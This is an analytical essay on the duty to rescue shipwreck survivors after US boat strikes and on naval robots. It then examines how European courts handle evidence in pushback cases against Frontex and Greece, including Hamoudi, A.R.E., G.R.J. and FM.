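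Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, explain two limits on the duty to rescue survivors. A warship need not stop for them while other enemy forces nearby could attack it. The duty also covers only what is "possible", which means what is reasonable in the circumstances, judged in good faith on the information available. The first limit would rarely excuse a failure to rescue after these strikes, which typically hit lone speedboats with no other force in sight. The second is a stronger excuse, because a drone can't lift anyone out of the sea.

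But the Red Cross commentary that Sparrow and colleagues quote places the duty on the parties to the conflict "as a whole". The duty on 30 December therefore depended on what the United States could have done, with all its ships and aircraft, for people it had just put in the water. Calling the Coast Guard was one possible measure. Another was having a ship or plane standing by before the strike, and nobody has explained publicly why there was none. Southern Command could reply that a nearby ship might warn the target, which could justify keeping the ship over the horizon but not leaving the nearest search plane in California.

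The government changes its legal description of the crew with each strike, from "narco-terrorists" while the boat is moving to "individuals in distress" once it has sunk. If the conflict is real, the military is responsible for the survivors, who may become its prisoners. If they are ordinary people in distress, the military had no right to fire on them. Calling in the civilian rescue service lets the government avoid the consequences of both positions, including deciding what to do with prisoners.

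### Rafts for naval robots

Sparrow, a philosopher, McLaughlin, a former naval legal officer, and Howard, a political philosopher, anticipated part of this problem in 2017. They were writing about wars between navies, in which uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft would do more of the fighting. A crewed warship can usually rescue someone after an engagement, but an uncrewed vessel with no rescue equipment cannot. If it is the only vessel close enough to save a life, no measures are possible, so the treaty's requirement to take "all possible measures" does not protect the people in the water.

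Their reasons for keeping the duty are partly practical. Anyone who goes to sea may need rescue, but most crews will seldom have to provide it, so everyone benefits from the rule and the burden is small. Rescue also lets families learn what happened, gives the shipwrecked some hope, and treats an enemy who can no longer fight as a person in need. The engineers who design naval robots are unlikely to be adrift at sea, so they have less reason than sailors to think about rescue.

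One objection is that mines, torpedoes and cruise missiles have never carried rescue equipment, and nobody thinks their designers did wrong. Sparrow and colleagues reply that a torpedo destroys itself, whereas many uncrewed systems stay in the area after firing and can carry out complicated tasks. A second objection is that a robot is only a tool, and the duty belongs to the people who use it. They agree, but reply that people need suitable tools to meet their duties. Rescue equipment would also make the systems heavier and more expensive, and rescuing people could reveal a submarine's position. They allow an exception where this would put lives or an important capability at serious risk, but point out that an uncrewed vessel risks no crew, which removes the usual excuse for not attempting a rescue.

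They propose three levels of equipment, according to the size of the craft:

1. Sensors that can recognise that people are probably in the water, and a way of telling other forces, including neutral and enemy ones, where they are.
2. Life rafts and flotation devices that the craft can release.
3. Space to take people aboard, on vessels large enough to replace a corvette. In 2017 they thought this was still beyond the available technology.

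Sparrow and colleagues think only the first level is plausible for aircraft. That level has failed in the boat strikes. In most of the cases above, the military knew there were survivors and passed on their position, but almost all of them died or disappeared because no one arrived in time. The second level looks more useful, and it seems more plausible for armed aircraft than Sparrow and colleagues assumed. A Hellfire missile weighs about 50 kilograms, more than a packed six-person aviation raft, so an aircraft that can carry several missiles could carry a raft in place of one.

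A raft would not have saved the two men the military deliberately killed on 2 September. Rescue equipment helps only if commanders are willing to use it. A rule requiring it would still remove the excuse that nothing could be done, and someone would have to explain each decision not to drop a raft.

### Courts, the Commission and Congress

Two cases seek a review of the strikes by outside bodies. In one, filed early in 2026, the families of two Trinidadian men killed by a strike in the Caribbean sued the administration in a US federal court. They argue that "premeditated and intentional killings lack any plausible legal justification", according to CBS. Before the court considers whether the killings were lawful, the government can argue that judges may not review military decisions, or that the intelligence is secret.

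In December 2025 relatives of Alejandro Carranza Medina, a 42-year-old Colombian, complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, saying he had been fishing when a US strike destroyed his boat. The Commission's ruling against Cuba should help them on jurisdiction. The Commission can investigate, publish findings and recommend compensation, but it can't compel the Pentagon to hand over its video. The United States has also never accepted the authority of the Inter-American Court, whose judgments are binding.

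The Pentagon's inspector general has better access to the files but a much narrower task. In May 2026 his office announced a review of whether the military had followed its standard six-phase targeting process. The office said it would not examine whether the strikes were legal, though a strike could follow every phase and still be unlawful.

Congress has had the most power but has made limited use of it. In 2025 both chambers voted down resolutions to stop military action that Congress had not authorised, and the annual defence bill withheld part of the defence secretary's travel budget until the armed services committees received unedited video of the strikes. Lawmakers were still demanding in June 2026 that the Pentagon publish the full 2 September recording, Toropin reported.

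## Court fact-finding: proving a case when the state holds the recordings

Someone who claims damages from an EU agency normally has to prove that the agency seriously breached a rule that protects individuals, that the claimant suffered real and certain damage, and that the breach directly caused it. Judges can consider these conditions in any order and need not consider the rest if the claimant fails on one. This burden of proof works well enough for a company that says it lost a contract because of an unlawful decision, since the company has letters and accounts to use as evidence.

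The rule that claimants must prove their case works badly for people whom officials have put back to sea. Officials usually take the person's phone, record no name and issue no order that a lawyer could challenge. An agency or a coast guard holds the flight track, the video and the emails to rescue centres. A court that finds no proof that the claimant was there can dismiss the case without asking what the aircraft filmed, as the EU's General Court did in Alaa Hamoudi's case.

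### Hamoudi's case against Frontex

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hamoudi v Frontex* (2025) sets out the account of Hamoudi, a Syrian who said he landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people at about 7.30 a.m. on 28 April 2020. They climbed a hill, where he took photographs and videos and sent them to an acquaintance in Austria. The group asked residents to call the police. By his account, officers confiscated the phones and drove the group back to the beach. Officials then put everyone on an orange life raft with no engine and made them change boats twice at sea. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the following afternoon. He said that a surveillance plane working for Frontex had flown over them twice that day.

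Turkey detained him for ten days, ordered his expulsion and kept his passport. He later reached Germany, and in March 2022 he asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, to make Frontex pay him €500,000. His evidence was his written statement, an article by the investigative outlet Bellingcat with two videos, and four screenshots from the videos that he said showed him. The court's list of evidence did not include the pictures he had sent to Austria.

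The General Court dismissed Hamoudi's claim in December 2023 without a hearing. It objected that he was not sure the journey had been in April, that he had named none of the other passengers, and that nobody could match the man in the screenshots to his passport. It also held that a claimant's own testimony generally has little value. The judges refused his request to obtain Frontex's operational plan, its correspondence with Greece, its incident database entries for the two days and the EU anti-fraud office's report on the agency. Because they found that he had not proved any damage, they did not consider what Frontex had done.

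On 18 December 2025 the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice set that decision aside on appeal. It kept the ordinary rule on proof but held that judges must adapt it when it makes proof impossible or excessively difficult, because the EU's Charter guarantees an effective remedy. People in a pushback can rarely collect evidence, especially without their phones. Frontex probably has some, since the law requires it to gather operational data and monitor respect for fundamental rights, and it was running two operations around Samos at the time. A damages claim may also be the only effective way to bring the agency before an EU court, so too high a standard of proof would give it immunity in practice.

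A claimant in this position therefore needs only prima facie evidence that Frontex participated in a pushback and that he or she was there. The claimant's statement must be detailed, specific, consistent and credible, and judges must read it alongside the rest of the file. They cannot reject it merely because the claimant has forgotten the exact date or cannot identify the other passengers. The Bellingcat article could not prove the incident conclusively, because the lower court had been unable to verify its sources. But it described the same landing, the same kind of raft and the same Turkish rescue, and with that support it no longer mattered that the screenshots were blurred.

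It isn't clear whether testimony alone would be enough. In one paragraph the judges found Hamoudi's statement sufficient as prima facie evidence, but in others they relied on the statement and the article together, as a consistent body of evidence. Iftach Cohen and Sissy Katsoni raise this doubt in *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). They work for front-LEX, which represented Hamoudi, so they had reason to read the ruling in applicants' favour. They also point out that journalists do not reconstruct every pushback.

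### What the General Court must now ask for

Once a claimant has produced prima facie evidence, the General Court must investigate. In Hamoudi's case it should have obtained all the relevant information Frontex held about 28 and 29 April, and the Grand Chamber thought hearing him in person might also have helped. Frontex can't just answer that nobody told it about an incident, given its duties and its presence in the area. If neither the agency's evidence nor the court's inquiries rebut the claimant's evidence, the judges must treat the pushback and the claimant's presence at it as proved.

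Claimants can't use this procedure to search the agency's files at random. They must give the court at least minimal information showing why a document would be useful, as Hamoudi did for each of his requests. His strongest reason concerned the anti-fraud report, parts of which had leaked. Its investigators referred to collective expulsions on the two days in question and recorded that two Frontex units had confirmed the credibility of several published reports, including the Bellingcat article. Frontex's lawyers, meanwhile, were arguing that Hamoudi had no evidence of having been affected.

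He also argued that the absence of a proper report didn't show that the plane had seen nothing, because staff habitually didn't report what they saw. Journalists had found three operations on those dates in the incident database, all recorded, he said, as "prevention of departure". The entries alone couldn't show whether that label was accurate, but video from the plane might.

### A smaller shift than some commentators describe

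In *Hamoudi*, the judges wrote of "adapting" the burden of proof, as did the court's press office in *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025). Many lawyers have called the case a reversal of the burden. The Advocate General, who advises the judges without binding them, used the heading "Shifting of burden of proof" in his opinion, *Alaa Hamoudi v European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex)* (2025).

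The choice of word makes little difference for the two facts that the ruling covers, because Frontex loses on those facts if it has no answer to a credible account. The claimant must still prove that Frontex seriously breached the law and that the breach directly caused the damage.

The judgment does not say that "serious indications" are enough to establish both Frontex's involvement and causation, or that non-disclosure counts against the agency. Georgios Athanasiou reads both rules into it in *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The judges did say that Frontex must cooperate diligently with legal proceedings. A later court could rely on that duty to penalize the agency for withholding records, but that would be a new step.

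The Grand Chamber did not find Frontex liable and sent the case back to the General Court. It did the same that day in *WS and Others v Frontex*, a case about a return flight. Causation was also at issue there, according to Kunst's *Frontex before the EU Courts* (2026). By then, more than five and a half years after Hamoudi's night at sea, no EU court had examined Frontex's records of it.

### A.R.E. and G.R.J.

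The European Court of Human Rights already had a similar rule, under which a detailed, specific and consistent account normally obliges the government to answer. Two rulings it published on 7 January 2025 show how much more it may want in practice. Greece denied everything, including that the two applicants had been in the country on the dates they gave. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a legal blog, noted that this was the first such denial in a recent expulsion case.

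The judges borrowed their approach from secret detention cases, in which governments also deny having held the person. The standard is proof "beyond reasonable doubt", though strong and consistent inferences can meet it. If a government withholds crucial documents or can't explain what happened, the judges may draw strong inferences against it. Athanasiou attributes a similar rule to the Luxembourg court.

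In both cases the Strasbourg judges concluded that Greece had probably been carrying out systematic pushbacks. They still required each applicant to link their own story to that practice with concrete evidence, reasoning that otherwise anyone could tailor a story to fit the published reports. The concern is fair, but the rule is hard to meet for people whose phones the police have taken.

| What the applicant had to show | A.R.E., who won | G.R.J., who lost |
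|---|---|---|
| Presence in Greece | Photographs of her in the town of Nea Vyssa; sworn statements by a lawyer who saw her there | Photographs of his companion on Samos, none of him that the judges could identify |
| Custody of Greek officials | A live location and a map pin for a border guard station, sent by two different people | His own account |
| Return to Turkey | A Turkish court's decision two days after she crossed | A Turkish coastguard log and videos that the judges could not link to him |

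A.R.E. was a Turkish woman fleeing a prison sentence of more than six years. She said she crossed the river Evros, on the land border with Greece, at 5 a.m. on 4 May 2019 with two companions. The German institute IFHV noted that she documented her journey as it happened because she expected a pushback. She sent her brother a video at 1.54 p.m., and a journalist posted it that night. The next day Turkish officers arrested her beside the river, barefoot and without her belongings.

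Greece objected that the pictures had no metadata showing when and where they were taken, and could date from an earlier trip. The applicant replied that WhatsApp strips metadata, and that she would not have gone home voluntarily while fleeing a prison sentence. She also told the European Court of Human Rights that Greece could have checked cameras at the border guard station and along the roads. The government submitted a police document as evidence that the town square had no cameras, but it was based on an inspection five years after the events. The government gave no information about the station's camera.

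The court found that Greece had detained her without a legal basis and then pushed her back. It rejected one claim, by six votes to one, because she had produced no prima facie evidence that the return itself had endangered her life or involved ill-treatment, according to the court's press release (European Court of Human Rights (2025)). Her witness and the location messages covered the town and the station but not the river.

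G.R.J., a fifteen-year-old Afghan, said that officials had taken him and a friend from the refugee camp on Samos on 9 September 2020 and left them at sea on a raft. Official records supported parts of his story. The UN refugee agency told the judges that it had recorded the return of two Afghan boys from Samos that day and had later contacted them in Turkey. The Greek coastguard's own log listed a rubber dinghy with two people in Turkish waters at 2.35 p.m. The government said that the pair had been heading for Greece and had turned round when they saw the patrol vessel. The judges found this unconvincing because the raft had no motor or paddles.

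The applicant in *G.R.J. v. Greece* (2024) lost his case at the European Court of Human Rights. The judges explained that the log did not identify the two people, and that the Greek and Turkish entries contained different information. His lawyers needed three USB drives to submit the pictures, and gave conflicting explanations of who had photographed whom. An expert report by Forensic Architecture relied on selfies by both boys, but the file had no selfie of him on the hillside where he was supposed to have taken one. In a 2022 asylum interview he said coastguards had repeatedly sent him back, but did not mention reaching Samos. The court's summary, *Rulings concerning Greece* (2025), describes his statements as contradictory at times.

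A.R.E. had independent witnesses and a foreign court record, while G.R.J. relied on a few people's pictures and memories. His case also shows that surveillance records may not identify the people in them. A coastguard log can place a raft with two people at a certain location at 2.35 p.m. without recording who they were, and video from a plane kilometres away will rarely show a recognisable face.

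Hamoudi might have struggled in Strasbourg, because he too had no recognisable picture of himself. Both courts state a similar rule, that a claimant's prima facie evidence prevails if nobody rebuts it. But the Luxembourg judges accepted a consistent statement and one press article as prima facie evidence, which is less than Strasbourg accepts. This lower threshold is easier to justify because the General Court must then investigate before it decides.

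Neither court can fully make up for a poor investigation by national authorities. A Greek prosecutor dismissed A.R.E.'s complaint, remarking that the police never carried out pushbacks, without checking whether her pictures were authentic. Prosecutors often discontinue such cases for an alleged lack of evidence, according to *Evidencing Pushbacks in Light of a Systematic Practice* (2025). An earlier case, *Safi and Others v. Greece*, concerned a fatal sinking during a coastguard operation. The Strasbourg judges held Greece responsible for the poor investigation, which had left them unable to decide whether the crew had been attempting a pushback.

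### *FM v Frontex*

Unlike Hamoudi, who sued over something that had already happened to him, FM is challenging ongoing flights. He is a young Sudanese man in hiding in Libya who wants to cross the Mediterranean. He fears that a Frontex aircraft will find his boat and that Libyan forces will take him back to detention and torture. In May 2024 his lawyers asked Frontex to stop part of its surveillance in the central Mediterranean, and on 4 October they sued.

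According to the notice of the case, *Action brought on 4 October 2024* (General Court of the European Union, 2024), FM wants the judges to declare that Frontex unlawfully failed to act. He is not asking for money. He relies on Article 46(4) of the Frontex Regulation, which requires the agency's director to suspend or end an activity if the director considers that there are violations of fundamental rights "related to the activity" that are serious or likely to persist. His lawyers argue separately about information that Frontex gives to Libyan bodies directly and information that reaches them indirectly, presumably through other countries' rescue centres.

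Frontex relies on its usual argument that it need only inform the responsible rescue centre, according to *FM v Frontex*, a page by Refugees in Libya, which brought the case with front-LEX. FM's side answers that the ban on returning people to torture is part of the EU's constitutional law and binds Frontex alongside the duty to inform.

Frontex first tried to have the case dismissed as inadmissible. On 11 April 2025 the General Court put off that question until its final judgment and ordered the agency to file a defence on the substance. Campaigners say that no earlier case by people affected by Frontex's activities had got that far. The court could still find the claim inadmissible. FM is suing over a crossing he has yet to make, and an earlier action for failure to act, concerning the Aegean, failed in 2022 because Frontex had replied to the applicants' request. Under EU case law even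 a refusal can count as a reply, which is probably why FM also argues that Frontex never properly defined its position or justified its refusal.

### Libyan forces in the middle

After Frontex sends an email, a Libyan officer decides to send a boat, its crew takes people aboard, and guards in Tripoli beat them. In a damages claim, Frontex would argue that each of these decisions breaks the direct causal link the law requires. Athanasiou argues that an agency needn't be the sole cause, and that contributing to the harm should be enough if it knew, or should have known, what would follow. This is reasonable when interception and abuse are so regular, but *Hamoudi* doesn't establish it, because the judges never reached the question of causation.

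Athanasiou also writes that the judges might award FM damages, which he has not requested. Article 46(4) helps FM because it requires violations "related to" an activity, a looser connection than direct cause. He doesn't have to show that a particular email led a particular crew to a particular boat. A pattern may be enough, and Frontex's own figures show one, with Libyan boats picking up the people in about a third of its 2025 sightings.

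Frontex can reply that the article applies when the director "considers" that there are such violations, so judges should overturn his view only if it is clearly wrong. It can also argue that a relation requires more than Libya's use of information the agency had to send. The first reply is stronger, although a director who has read his own staff's reports of beatings would find it harder to defend doing nothing.

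*Hamoudi* is probably less useful to FM than his supporters hope. Frontex doesn't deny sending positions to Libya, so his case is mostly about what the law requires. *Hamoudi* could still help his lawyers obtain internal incident reports, which would show what the director knew. FM also has an advantage over Hamoudi, because Frontex was supporting a Greek operation in the Aegean and could say Greece was responsible, whereas the flights and emails in the pre-frontier area are its own. The regulation makes Frontex fully accountable for activities for which it is solely responsible.

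The case was still pending in late November 2026, and new material keeps appearing. According to EUobserver, a Libyan crew ran over a boat with children aboard in the interception of 19 June, after Frontex had given Libyan officials the boat's position. It is uncertain whether the judges will accept evidence that surfaced so late. If FM wins, Frontex will have to comply with the judgment, but it would not necessarily have to ground its aircraft. It might keep flying and change whom it tells about the boats it finds.

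### Criminal trials: Pylos and Cutro

In a criminal trial, missing records help the accused, because prosecutors must prove what each defendant knew and did. Neither *Hamoudi* nor the Strasbourg rules change that. The presumption of innocence protects both coastguard officers and passengers accused of smuggling.

Both survivors and coastguard members have faced charges over the trawler *Adriana*, which sank off Pylos in June 2023. Greek prosecutors first charged nine Egyptian survivors, but a court in Kalamata dropped the case in May 2024 because the trawler had sunk in international waters. After survivors complained about the coastguard, a naval prosecutor in Piraeus charged 17 of its members in May 2025. The patrol vessel had produced no video, so other recordings matter more. The coastguard says in its defence that the passengers refused help. In early 2025 the BBC reported on a leaked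 recording of a call in which an officer at the Greek coordination centre told the man steering the trawler to tell an approaching ship that those aboard did not want to go to Greece. The call doesn't prove that the passengers wanted to be rescued, but it makes their refusal much weaker evidence.

The wreck at Cutro, near Crotone in southern Italy, killed at least 94 people in February 2023. The dispute is about how officials reacted to a surveillance report. The evening before the wreck, a Frontex plane had reported that the boat was floating well, with one person on deck and strong heat signals from the hatches, which suggested that many more were below. Italy sent police vessels, which turned back in bad weather, but it did not start a rescue operation. In July 2025 a judge in Crotone sent six officers of the financial police and the coastguard to trial.

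Prosecutors can cite the heat signals and the lack of visible life jackets in the plane's report, and the defence can use the same report to argue that nobody had declared distress and the boat was seaworthy. The report shows what the officers could have known at 11 p.m., but the court also needs the weather forecasts, the police vessels' messages and the calls between control rooms to decide what they should have done by 4 a.m.

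Salzano notes that Leggeri, Frontex's former director, is under investigation in France over alleged crimes against humanity linked to his time in charge. Internal files could matter most in this case. Flight records could show what crews saw, but investigators would need emails, reports and witnesses to show what information reached him.

### One pullback, three sets of evidence

Suppose that at 9.10 a.m. a Frontex plane finds a rubber boat with 61 people in the Libyan search-and-rescue region. At 9.25 Frontex emails the position to the Libyan, Italian and Maltese centres, but it sends no mayday relay. A charity ship is 24 nautical miles away, two hours' sailing at 12 knots, but nobody calls it. A Libyan patrol boat arrives at 12.40, and its crew beats passengers with ropes and takes everyone to Tripoli. Guards there hold one man for two months and beat him repeatedly. Eighteen months later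 he reaches Germany and sues Frontex for damages. This example assumes that the *Hamoudi* rule also covers pullbacks, a question no court has yet decided.

| Question | No recordings | Partial logs | Full video and radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he aboard? | Yes, if his account is credible and nobody rebuts it | Yes; the passenger count supports him | Yes; the beating on film also matches his account |
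| Did Frontex send the position? | Not proved unless Frontex admits it | Yes | Yes |
| Did the patrol boat use it? | Not proved | Likely, but another source is possible | Yes, if the crew steers by the plane's updates |
| Could another ship have come? | Ship-tracking data may show it | Yes, from ship-tracking data | Yes, and the radio record shows that nobody called it |

Without recordings, he has only his own statement and perhaps a charity's report of an interception that day. Before *Hamoudi* he would probably have lost at once. Now the General Court would have to ask Frontex for its files, but Frontex might answer that it no longer has any, since he has five years to sue and Frontex must generally delete personal data after 90 days. The court could accept that Libyan forces intercepted him and still dismiss the claim because no evidence connects Frontex to the patrol boat. Frontex would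 then benefit from having kept no files, unless the EU courts adopt the European Court of Human Rights' rule on adverse inferences.

Partial logs strengthen his case considerably. The database records 61 people in a rubber boat, and the email shows when Frontex told Tripoli. At four knots, the boat would have travelled 13 nautical miles in the three and a quarter hours before the interception. If the patrol boat found it about that far along its reported course, the crew probably had Frontex's information. But a passenger may also have phoned the Libyan coastguard with the boat's position. The judges would have to decide whether a probable link is direct enough, and Frontex would still deny that sending the email was unlawful.

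The full video and radio recordings could remove the doubt about the position. They might show the plane giving the patrol boat an updated course and the crew turning towards it. They would also show that Frontex staff watched the beating. They would not cover what the guards did on land, so the claimant would still need medical evidence and witnesses to prove most of the damage.

The video might also help Frontex. If it showed one of the rubber tubes collapsing at 12.30, ten minutes before the patrol boat arrived, Frontex could argue that its email had saved 61 people from drowning. The claimant would answer that if someone had called the charity ship at 9.25, it would have reached them at 11.25, more than an hour before the tube collapsed.
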